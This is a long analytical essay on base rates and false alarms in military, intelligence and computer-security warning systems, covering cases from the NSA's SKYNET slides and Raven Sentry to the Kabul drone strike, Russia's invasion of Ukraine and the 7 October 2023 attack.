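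Another reply is that governments rarely consult a warning system on an ordinary day. In a crisis, analysts might put the chance of attack at 5% before any alarm. A single alarm would then raise that to about 84%, even though the same detector's alarms were right only 2.6% of the time in the earlier case.

But a crisis also changes the activity that the detector picks up. Both sides recall officers, disperse aircraft and hold exercises, often because they fear each other. Once the false-alarm rate passes roughly 5%, an alarm is more likely to be false than true. If this activity raises the rate to 20%, an alarm has only about a 21% chance of being true. An analyst who relies on the peacetime rate would therefore badly overrate an alarm during a crisis, when it matters most.

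The 5% may also already reflect the troop movements that set off the detector, in which case the calculation counts them twice.

### When a probable false alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually false can still justify a response. Let *p* be the probability of attack, C_false the cost of acting when no attack is coming, and C_miss the extra damage from failing to act when one is. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when:

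p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, a government should respond when the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. An alarm that signals a 2.6% chance exceeds that threshold. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, a government that responded to every alarm over ten years would expect about 36 units of harm from false alarms and 1 more from the small chance of a miss, compared with 100 if it never responded.

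Computer security testers make a similar trade-off. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security alerts, gives nine times as much weight to catching real attacks as to avoiding false alarms, because a missed intruder may steal data while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. If this means that missing an attack is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, an agent should treat an alert as an attack when the probability that it is real exceeds 10%.

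A military alert can start a war, because the rival may see it and prepare to strike first. Suppose responding to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, as before, but also has a 2% chance of starting a war as damaging as the attack it was meant to stop. The average harm from a false alarm rises from 1 unit to 3, and the threshold for responding rises from 1% to 2.9%. An alarm with a 2.6% chance of being real no longer justifies the response. If the government kept responding to every alarm, the roughly 36 false ones over ten years would give it about an even chance of starting a war.

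The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but an alert can change it. If a government responds to an alarm by going on alert, its rival may become frightened and begin preparing to attack, so the next alarm could be more accurate.

The threshold is far higher for a nuclear launch. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so C_false is at least about as large as C_miss, and the threshold is at least about 50%. It is even higher if launching would save few lives, because C_miss includes only the damage that acting could prevent.

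Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between responding to every signal, which is costly, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless. Waiting suits strategic warning better than tactical warning, where an officer may have only minutes to decide.

### Searching for terrorists after 2001

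The base rate became a political question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American agencies took an interest in data mining, the search of large databases for patterns that predict future events. In 2003 Congress cut funding for the best-known programme, the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness, over privacy concerns. The following year a congressional watchdog still counted 14 planned or running programmes for analysing intelligence and detecting terrorist activity.

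Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that predictive searches of this kind could not find terrorists. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialised in linking records, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They pointed out that the CIA had known about two of the hijackers since early 2000. In August 2001 the FBI gave the search for one of them to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The other was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. Several hijackers had booked flights using shared addresses, telephone numbers and credit cards, so following the links from those two men could have exposed others.

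Jonas and Harper supported that kind of search, which begins with a known suspect, but objected to programs that begin with a statistical pattern and look for anyone who fits it. Banks can build such a pattern for card fraud from thousands of examples a year, but major terrorist attacks came once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently. They argued that flagging anyone unusual would be no better, because terrorists could behave as normally as possible.

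Their main example of false alarms came from Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. Soon after the attacks, Asher searched American records for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he thought most threatening, five of whom were hijackers. More than 99% of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

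The same list can support the opposite conclusion. Nineteen hijackers in a population of 300 million is about one in 16 million, while one in 240 people on Asher's list was a hijacker. Someone on the list was therefore about 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as someone picked at random. An NSA data miner quoted by Abbott Analytics (2010) defended such work on these grounds, admitting that "we'll probably be wrong 99 percent of the time" but saying that random guessing would be far worse. Asher chose his criteria after the attacks, so his figures overstate how well the method works and can't settle the matter.

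In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, gave the US Senate the fullest defence of data mining. He accepted that a single test would fail even if it were highly accurate. Applied to 300 million people of whom 3,000 are terrorists, a test that is right 99.9% of the time would flag 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people. But he argued that real systems screen in stages, and each stage examines only the people flagged by the previous one. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 2,994 terrorists and 300 innocent people, so 91% of the people still flagged would be terrorists.

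This is the same argument as the one for two independent detectors, and it has the same weakness. A journalist who often telephones militants will probably be flagged at the first stage for the calls and at the second for the travel that goes with them. Taipale cited research on model systems in which stages greatly reduced false positives, but said real systems needed more study.

He also disputed the claim that there was nothing to learn from, because programs could learn to recognise the preparations for an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, which are much more common than attacks. But ordinary criminals do these things too, and a program trained on their crimes would mostly find ordinary criminals. Preparations for war raise the same difficulty, since there are many mobilisations to learn from but few precede an attack.

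Taipale had a better answer to the objection that terrorists would adapt. Avoiding detection takes effort and leaves its own traces. When British forces in Northern Ireland blocked a main road, they often watched the side roads to see who turned off.

The two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Taipale wanted the results used only to decide whom to examine next, never as proof of guilt, and noted that Jonas himself had called data mining useful for choosing which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to look at first. They disagreed mainly about how much harm a mistaken match does. In 1971 an American court approved a profile for picking out possible hijackers at airports, although only 6% of the people searched were armed. A hit rate that low is reasonable for an airport search, but Jonas and Harper were thinking of three million investigations, which would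 take agents away from genuine leads.

Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, set three conditions for data mining to work: attacks must be reasonably common, they must have a well-defined profile, and false alarms must do little harm. Card fraud meets all three. About 1% of American cards were stolen and misused each year, so if a test checked each card once, caught 99% of the misused cards and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, half of its alarms would be correct. A search for a state preparing a surprise attack ordinarily meets none of the conditions, though it can temporarily meet the first during a crisis.

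Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult for outsiders to know which of the programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

### The SKYNET slides

One test became public when The Intercept (2015) published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *SKYNET*, a 2012 NSA presentation, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. The program used records of each phone's locations and contacts, not the content of calls, to build a pattern of life, then looked for phones with patterns like those of known couriers. Suspicious signs included overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and a phone that only received calls.

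The analysts had the phones of just seven known couriers. They removed one at a time, trained the program on the rest, and checked whether it could find the missing one among a random sample of Pakistani phones, all of which they assumed to be innocent. They then set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, and measured how many other phones it flagged. The third column here multiplies their rates by 55 million:

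| Method | False-alarm rate | False matches among 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

A false-alarm rate as low as 0.008% can still produce mostly wrong matches. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers (an invented figure), the program would find 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, and about 1% of its matches would be right. For half the matches to be right, there would have to be 8,800 couriers.

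The slides show analysts looking at the highest scores, where the matches should be better. They do not show anyone treating every phone above the threshold as a courier's, so these totals do not mean that the NSA wrongly accused 4,400 or 99,000 people. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under surveillance, a real improvement on the fewer than one expected by chance. But being under surveillance does not make someone a courier, and the slides give no classification for the owners of the other 479.

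The error rates are uncertain. Finding about half of seven couriers is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 90%. The lower false-alarm rate is based on about eight false alarms among 100,000 phones tested. To get more training data, the analysts also searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phone numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The program may have learned partly what the analysts already thought a courier looked like. The slides describe the results as preliminary.

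The top-scoring phone among those travelling between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, and his work required him to travel and make contacts much as a courier would. The NSA labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. According to The Intercept, the slide already carried a watch-list number for him, so SKYNET apparently did not create the suspicion. Its score could easily have looked like confirmation, even though the score and the suspicion may have come from the same reporting trips.

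Critics feared that SKYNET was choosing targets for drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program did so alone, and more likely that people weighed such analysis alongside other sources. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), which summarises a second set of slides, gives this view slight support because it lists "analytic triage" after the automated steps. The public record does not show how much weight anyone gave to a score.

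The law is unclear about how much doubt is acceptable, and neither an addition to the Geneva Conventions nor the US military's legal manual gives a probability. The addition tells armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Just Security reports that the manual rejected this as a binding presumption and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information available.

### Unusual activity and hostile activity

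SKYNET looked for people who resembled known couriers. Anomaly detection has no such examples of the enemy, so it learns what is normal and treats everything unfamiliar as suspect. *Outside the Closed World* (2010), by the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, explains why this works much less well on computer networks than machine learning does elsewhere. Learning programs are good at finding more examples like those they were trained on. A spam filter, for instance, trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector trains on ordinary activity alone.

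That would be reasonable if normal activity were uniform and attacks were the main exception. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that network traffic varies enormously even when nobody is attacking. New software, a broken machine or a sudden rush of visitors can all look strange. The detector can correctly flag unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this difference a semantic gap. More computing power does not close it, because the missing information is about what the activity is for.

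A detector that flags the strangest 1% of days at a border will flag about 36 days in ten years of complete peace. It may also fail to flag the day of an attack if the rival has disguised the attack as a familiar exercise.

Sommer and Paxson thought anomaly detection could still be useful. They advised designers to look for one narrow kind of attack, to find out why the detector flags what it does, and to test it on real traffic. Network operators can follow this advice because they can usually inspect the machine that set off the alarm, but an analyst watching another government can seldom inspect its plans.

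Heather Roff's *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) examines this difficulty in EMBERS, an American research system that forecast civil unrest and other events from news, social media and government reports. Protests are frequent and public, so analysts could list real ones in ten Latin American countries and grade the forecasts against that list. Many of the forecasts were right. When the list ended, researchers proposed a program to extend it. Roff objected that the forecasts would then be graded against other estimates.

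Such estimates can be poor. One study that Roff cites checked GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports, and found that it assigned the right category to only 16% of events on average and 35% of protests. That error rate is serious for anyone using the data to judge forecasts. Roff calls it worse than flipping a coin, but that comparison doesn't suit a choice among many categories. There may be nothing to check forecasts of intentions against. If no attack follows a warning, the rival may never have planned one, or the warning may have put it off.

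### False-alarm rates measured in 2026

Computer security still provides the best measurements. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and thirteen a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. That last group corresponds to misreading intentions, since the activity was real but had an innocent purpose.

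The proportion of false alarms here depends on what counts as an attack. Nearly every alert was false if only successful break-ins count, but more than a quarter were right if failed attempts count too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, also reports a figure of about 0.01% from one large organisation, so other centres may differ. It still identifies Axelsson's base-rate problem as a main reason analysts are exhausted.

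Better software has reduced false alarms, but they still outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. In *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026), a neural network cut the false-alarm rate on a standard set of recorded traffic from 5.5% to 2.0% while catching about 98.8% of attacks. On a network handling 50,000 events an hour, a 2.0% rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts an hour.

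Systems do much better when something has already narrowed the search. *ADR* (2026) describes a live system that monitors a company's AI agents and passes suspicious sessions to people. Reviewers judged 34% of these sessions to be real threats and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly the company's own staff testing its defences.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports the best result. Customers graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Like the border detector in a crisis, the system starts from a high base rate, much higher than that of a program that scans all traffic, because it looks for further evidence within incidents already under investigation. Customers graded few of the alerts, and those they chose may not be typical.

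Analysts who face too many false alarms often narrow the rule that produces them. An engineer might exempt a backup program that copies thousands of files every night. This stops the false alarms, but an intruder who steals files through the backup program won't set off the rule either. *The Exclusion Ratchet* explains that such exclusions, unlike sorting the alerts, change the rule permanently, and its title refers to the way they accumulate.

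## 2017 to 2023: machine learning in military warning, and the attacks on Ukraine and Israel

Much military evidence comes as images, and for decades a person had to look at each one. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes as using AI to sift huge amounts of surveillance imagery for useful information. Once software could recognise a vehicle in a photograph, it could also count vehicles every day and detect changes in the number.

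### From a full car park to an alert

Suppose an army wants to watch the car park outside a rival's headquarters. It needs a "pattern of life", which is a baseline built from the repeated movements and habits of a person, vehicle, ship or unit.

The system first collects observations, each with a time and a place, such as satellite photographs, ships' tracks or mobile phone positions. The collection always has gaps. Cloud hides a car park on some days, and a satellite that passes at ten every morning never records what happens at night.

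Software then turns each observation into features, the numbers the rest of the system uses. An image-recognition program might reduce a photograph to a count of 180 vehicles. A ship's track might become an average speed, the length of each stop and the distance from its usual route. Anything the designers did not choose to measure is lost, so if the program counts vehicles without recording their type, 180 staff cars and 180 ambulances produce the same number.

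The system learns from several months of counts that the car park holds 120 vehicles on an average Tuesday morning, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 15. It scores each new count by how many standard deviations it is from that average. A count of 180 scores (180 − 120) ÷ 15, or 4. A neural network can learn a far more complicated baseline from hundreds of features, but its score still measures how unusual the activity is.

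Someone must also choose the score that triggers an alert. If the counts follow a bell curve, chance alone will push one above a score of 3 about once in 740 observations. With a threshold of 3, an army that watched 10,000 such sites every day would get 13 or 14 false alerts a day. It would probably get more, because car parks also fill up for inspections and funerals.

Each alert goes to an analyst, who may order a sharper photograph or check whether the rival has announced an exercise. But if frequent exercises had raised the standard deviation to 40 without changing the average, 180 vehicles would score only 1.5, too low to alert the analyst. Egypt used frequent exercises to condition Israeli analysts in much the same way in 1973.

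### Where examples of hostile behaviour come from

Unlike an anomaly detector, a program that estimates the chance of an attack needs past examples that someone has labelled hostile or harmless.

Real attacks supply the best labels, but there are few of them. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint American and British report, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found that most conflict datasets hold dozens or hundreds of examples at best, while they would like tens of thousands. They compare the problem with weather forecasting, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that meteorologists know well. A surprise invasion may look like an extension of an ordinary exercise, but the decision behind it is different.

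Designers can get more training examples by adding riots, coups and civil wars, but the model then learns to predict instability in general, which may not help a warning officer. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Denmark will be more stable than Niger in two years' time, a prediction few policymakers would need.

Simulation can supply as many training examples as needed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works for missiles and aircraft, because engineers understand the physics and can test the results. Nobody understands how leaders decide to go to war nearly as well, so a program trained on simulated invasions would mostly learn what the simulation's designers believed about them.

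Analysts can also label activity themselves, which is quick but teaches the program to reproduce their judgement, including their mistakes. The NSA took this risk when it added phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns to its examples of couriers.

Even good labels go out of date. Probasco and colleagues note that programs which had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A mobilisation would also change habits, and could cause similar failures.

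### Raven Sentry

The Taliban attacked often enough in Afghanistan to provide real labels for machine learning. The United States had fewer people to analyse intelligence as it withdrew troops in 2019, and that October a small team of intelligence officers began building a warning program called Raven Sentry. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the project, later described it in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* summarises his article.

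The team first studied the history of attacks, some of which had happened in the same places as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s, at the same time of year and with identical weapons. The officers broke past attacks into components, labelled them, and trained a neural network on three declassified databases. The program estimated the risk of an attack on each district or provincial centre and the likely number of casualties.

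It drew current information from 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news, social media posts, weather reports and satellite images. It monitored activity around mosques, religious schools and known meeting points, and movement along old infiltration routes. Several anomalies usually had to occur together to cross the threshold. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, it was not raining and the moon was less than 30% illuminated.

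Those weather conditions show when an attack would be convenient. They would be very weak evidence of whether a government at peace meant to start a war, but the Taliban were already fighting one. Their intention to attack could largely be assumed, so Raven Sentry mainly had to estimate when and where they would do it. That is a much easier problem than the one Israel faced in 1973.

Spahr said that by October 2020 the program was 70% accurate, about as good as human analysts but much faster. The figure is difficult to interpret because The Decoder does not report what counted as a hit: how soon after a warning an attack had to come, how close to the predicted place, or whether the casualty estimate also had to be right. Suppose the program watched 100 districts for 100 days, making 10,000 daily judgements, and the Taliban attacked on 200 of those district-days. "70% accurate" could then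 describe very different programs:

| Possible meaning | Attacks it warned of | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70% of its 100 warnings were right | 70 of 200 | 30 |
| It warned of 70% of attacks | 140 of 200 | any number |
| 70% of its daily judgements were right | 0 to 200 | 2,800 to 3,000 |

A program of the last kind would be nearly useless, since one that never gave a warning would be right 98% of the time. Spahr more likely meant something closer to one of the first two. But to judge Raven Sentry's false alarms, we would need to know how many warnings were not followed by an attack, and how many quiet days there were. Even then, some warnings may have looked false because officers took measures that put off an attack.

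The gain in speed is more convincing. Analysts treated the program's output as fallible and used it to decide where to point spy satellites and whose communications to intercept. The program could be useful for this even with many false alarms. Spahr also expected opponents to learn how to deceive such programs, as Iraqi insurgents had learned to burn tyres to spoil the view from American aircraft. Raven Sentry shut down in 2021, so opponents had little time to learn how to deceive it.

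### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

In July 2021 US Northern Command, which defends North America, held the third of its Global Information Dominance Experiments with all 11 US combatant commands. According to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), the scenario involved a rival of comparable strength and threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal, but much of the experiment is classified.

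General Glen VanHerck, the command's head, explained the method to reporters using the example of a car park (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). Software learned the average number of cars at a location, detected changes, and raised an alert when the count crossed a set limit, so that staff could direct a satellite to look more closely. VanHerck said his staff had been doing this for over a year and that it gave them days of warning, rather than minutes or hours.

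The satellites and radars already collected the data, but analysts might take days to reach it. He did not credit any new technology or sensors. In a related project, his command had found that it was leaving about 98% of the raw data from its northern radars unanalysed. If a photograph would otherwise wait three days for an analyst, a program that reads it immediately does give three more days.

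The software gave VanHerck earlier notice of activity, but a commander who learns on Monday instead of Thursday that a car park is full still has to find out why. VanHerck gave no example of a real attack that the software had predicted, and he did not say how many of its alerts were false alarms.

One reporter asked about a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which officers already worried about an adversary's intentions would read all this information in light of that worry. VanHerck replied that humans still made every decision, and that earlier warning would make escalation less likely because leaders could telephone the other side or position forces to deter it. He was right that a late warning leaves fewer and often harsher choices, but keeping humans in charge does not remove their assumptions, which were the reporter's concern. Positioning forces would also be unusual behaviour for the rival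 to interpret.

### The Kabul drone strike

A month after that briefing, American forces in Kabul watched an innocent man for eight hours and concluded he was about to bomb the airport. The United States was evacuating people from Afghanistan, and on 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at an airport gate. ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, was planning more attacks. According to the transcript of a briefing by the general responsible for the region, CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

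On the morning of 29 August, as many as six drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there, and they followed it. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, used 66 pages of the military's own investigation to show how analysts interpreted his day:

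| What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Two men from the car collected a bag at the first stop | Contact with ISIS-K planners | Ahmadi was fetching a laptop from his boss's home |
| Men got in and out, some with bags or boxes | Members of the plot | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| The car followed an "erratic route" | Avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K told its members to do | He was running errands |
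| Men carefully loaded containers | Explosives | They were loading water for his family |
| Someone shut the gate after the car entered a walled courtyard | A staging point and an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home |

At 4:53 p.m., two minutes after the car reached the courtyard, a drone fired a missile at it. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The drones had recorded real events, so this was a misreading, not a sensor error. The misreading began with weak evidence. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports about Kabul. The compound should have narrowed the search, but Khan reports that the building Ahmadi visited was his boss's home.

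Analysts then treated ordinary behaviour as further evidence of a bomb. A bomber would pick up passengers, carry bags and load the car with care, but so would a man driving to work with colleagues and a laptop. If each observation was equally likely with or without a bomb, eight hours of them should not have changed the odds that there was one. The KGB's reports of routine blood appeals likewise should not have changed its estimate of the likelihood of war.

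The warnings were largely right. The next day, ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the supposed compound, and *New York Times* journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. But even good evidence that an attack would involve a white Toyota does little to show that any particular white Toyota is involved.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that the cause was "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and remember information that supports what one already believes. He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He recommended that strike teams share information better and include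 people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

General McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces did not have "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". General Said thought eight hours was too short for the careful analysis that might have exposed the mistake, and his view is more persuasive. A few weeks of tracks would probably have shown the same car making many of the same trips. Identifying the places where the car stopped would have been even quicker, because one was the aid organisation's office, which the strike team did not know. Khan reports that new intelligence indicated the attack would not come until the next day, but officers feared they would lose the car if they waited.

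After the missile hit, observers saw what they took for a second explosion and treated it as proof of a bomb. The military later judged that a propane tank had most likely caused it. Analysts had established within three hours that the strike had killed at least three children, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous" three days later. The Pentagon did not withdraw its claim about Ahmadi until 17 September.

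The published accounts describe people, not software, making these judgements. They also show how a wrong label can enter a training set. A program trained on the official record in the 19 days after the strike would have learned that careful loading, an indirect route and a walled courtyard meant a car bomb. Officials corrected the record after *New York Times* reporters interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues. Few drone killings in remote areas have been investigated in this way.

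### The build-up around Ukraine

Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. In April its defence minister said that the exercise was over and the troops would go home, but they left much of their equipment behind. Russia built up its forces again that autumn. It described its deployment in Belarus as a joint exercise that would end on 20 February 2022. On 15 February it announced that some units near Ukraine were returning to base, and on 24 February it invaded.

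Commercial satellites photographed much of the build-up, and hardly anyone disputed that the troops were there. Governments disagreed about their purpose, and those who doubted that an invasion was coming could point to the recent spring build-up, which had ended without one.

American and British officials have since said they also had secret intelligence about Russia's war plans. In early November 2021 President Biden sent the head of the CIA to Moscow to warn against an attack, and a month later American officials made public an estimate that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 the British government said Russia was looking for a pro-Russian leader to install in Kyiv. Much of the intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much it added to what the photographs showed.

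Some visible preparations also seemed to go further than a bluff required. In late January American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, though a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied the report at the time. Stored blood lasts only a few weeks, so moving it is wasteful for a state that does not expect casualties. The KGB had told its London officers to watch blood banks in 1983 for a similar reason. But a bluffer who knows that others are watching for blood supplies has a reason to move them.

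French and German officials were more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had also left many Europeans wary of intelligence they could not examine. Ukraine's government had a further reason to play down the threat in public, since panic would have damaged its economy even if no attack came.

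Those who doubted that Russia would invade were right that an invasion would go badly. Russia's force was too small to occupy a country of about 40 million people, and it gave up its attack on Kyiv within six weeks. But they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin had reached the same conclusion. American planners had misjudged Japan in much the same way in 1941.

A reasonable observer could still have been unsure in January 2022 whether Russia would invade Ukraine, because Putin may not have made a final decision. Biden first said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. Washington had earlier warned that Russia was preparing to be able to invade, which was similar to the CIA's conditional warning about Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

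### Rhombus Power's prediction

At least one company says its software predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A news agency caption in BTA's *Intelligence Embracing AI* (2024) states that Rhombus Power, an American firm, used generative AI to predict it four months ahead with 80% certainty. Its founder, Anshu Roy, says in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) that in late 2021 the company processed years of data, down to details such as local business transactions, to assess Russia's intentions.

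Local purchases are promising evidence, because an army staging a threat for foreign satellites may not think to fake them. The prediction is hard to assess because the public account of it comes mainly from the company's founder. Balakrishnan and colleagues sensibly call it "reportedly accurate".

Even if the account is entirely correct, one success is limited evidence. Rhombus gave the invasion an 80% chance, which is 1.6 times the probability given by a forecaster who said 50%, so the invasion should make us only slightly more confident that Rhombus was the better forecaster. Against someone who said 20%, the ratio would be 4. A proper test would include all of the company's forecasts from that period, especially any from the build-up in the spring of 2021, when an alarm would have been false.

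Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Rhombus and Raven Sentry together as signs of what AI could do for warning. *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, a post by Gradient Consulting, which works for Rhombus, says that Rhombus built Raven Sentry. If so, the two best-known successes of the period came from one supplier.

A source in British defence intelligence told *The Economist* that "things would have been much easier" with algorithms like Raven Sentry's before the invasion of Ukraine. Britain foresaw the invasion without them, so the source presumably meant that they would have made the work quicker.

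In April 2025 Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical crises reliably. They described two main obstacles, scarce data and the difficulty of anticipating an individual leader's decision. Models have improved a great deal since then, but both obstacles are inherent in the subject. The people they interviewed saw more promise in using AI to track the conditions that make conflict likely and to work out the possible consequences as soon as a crisis begins. Models built to predict where an event will happen usually forecast no more than a week ahead, and companies use them on places that analysts already watch closely, such as the Taiwan Strait.

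### The night before 7 October 2023

Israel had only a few hours of ambiguous signs before Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked on 7 October 2023. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

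The Israeli army published its main inquiries in February 2025. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that military intelligence and the army's Southern Command received at least five signs overnight, including suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. Officers found a plausible explanation for each one, mainly that similar things had happened in the previous weeks, months and years.

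The best-known sign was the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Fighters would need the cards to use Israeli phone networks after crossing the border. According to findings published in March 2025 by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, 45 cards were activated between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack (Michigan Public, 2025). Shin Bet noted that together with other signs this could point to an offensive, but its officers discounted the cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before.

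The sources disagree on how closely that night resembled earlier ones. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) says that earlier SIM card activations had turned out to be training, but that this time far more cards came on, over a wider area. The army and Shin Bet have denied a claim that 1,000 cards came on at once, telling The Jerusalem Post that the number was in the dozens and that Hamas had also activated the cards during previous incidents.

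The difference matters for any method that relies on a baseline. If the number was about the same as a year earlier, it was not an anomaly. If it was far larger, it was an anomaly, and the officers explained it as a bigger version of something familiar. Either way, one similar week in the previous year is a very short baseline. From it, the officers could tell that Hamas had activated the cards before without attacking, but not how often.

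Checking each sign separately for precedents was also a mistake. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Hamas trained on one night in 50, and each of the five signs appeared on 80% of training nights and hardly ever otherwise. Each sign would be familiar, but all five would appear together on only about one night in 150. If the signs were as likely before an attack as on a training night, and an attack came once in ten years, seeing all five would raise the probability of an attack from about 0.03% to 1.4%. That is still low, but it could justify waking people and moving troops.

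Israeli commanders did take some action. At 4:30 a.m. the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team went south in case of an infiltration. The offices of the prime minister and the defence minister were told of the signs during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake the two ministers. The response was far too small, partly because commanders were preparing for a much smaller raid than the one that came. DW reports that military planners had expected a ground attack at no more than eight points on the border, while Hamas had more than 60 routes.

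This stemmed from an Israeli belief that Hamas did not want a war, although the Israeli army's inquiry found that the group's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, had begun planning the attack as early as 2017. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault across the border more than a year in advance, but officers judged it beyond the group's ability. In 2021, the American government gave great weight to secret evidence of Russian plans, so the two cases differed both in whether officials had such evidence and in how far they believed it.

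Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* later described a string of emojis that apparently told members of Hamas's elite force to equip themselves with Israeli SIM cards. Even if the Israelis had understood the code that night, they might not have known whether an attack was coming, because fighters could also use the cards in a rehearsal.

It is not publicly known whether automated tools contributed to the misreading. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the army's findings, but that could equally mean cameras, fence sensors and intercepted calls or the software that interprets them. The known explanations for the SIM cards came from people who remembered earlier activations. If Shin Bet's comparison with the previous year is right, a program that judged only by the number of cards would probably have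 rated the night as normal too.

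## 2024 to 2026: language models that interpret the evidence

A program that counted SIM cards in Gaza could have given Israeli officers a number and perhaps an alert, but they would still have had to work out what the number meant. Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt that step too. Given the count, the previous year's count and a few intercepted messages, a model can write a paragraph explaining that Hamas is probably training, or is probably about to attack.

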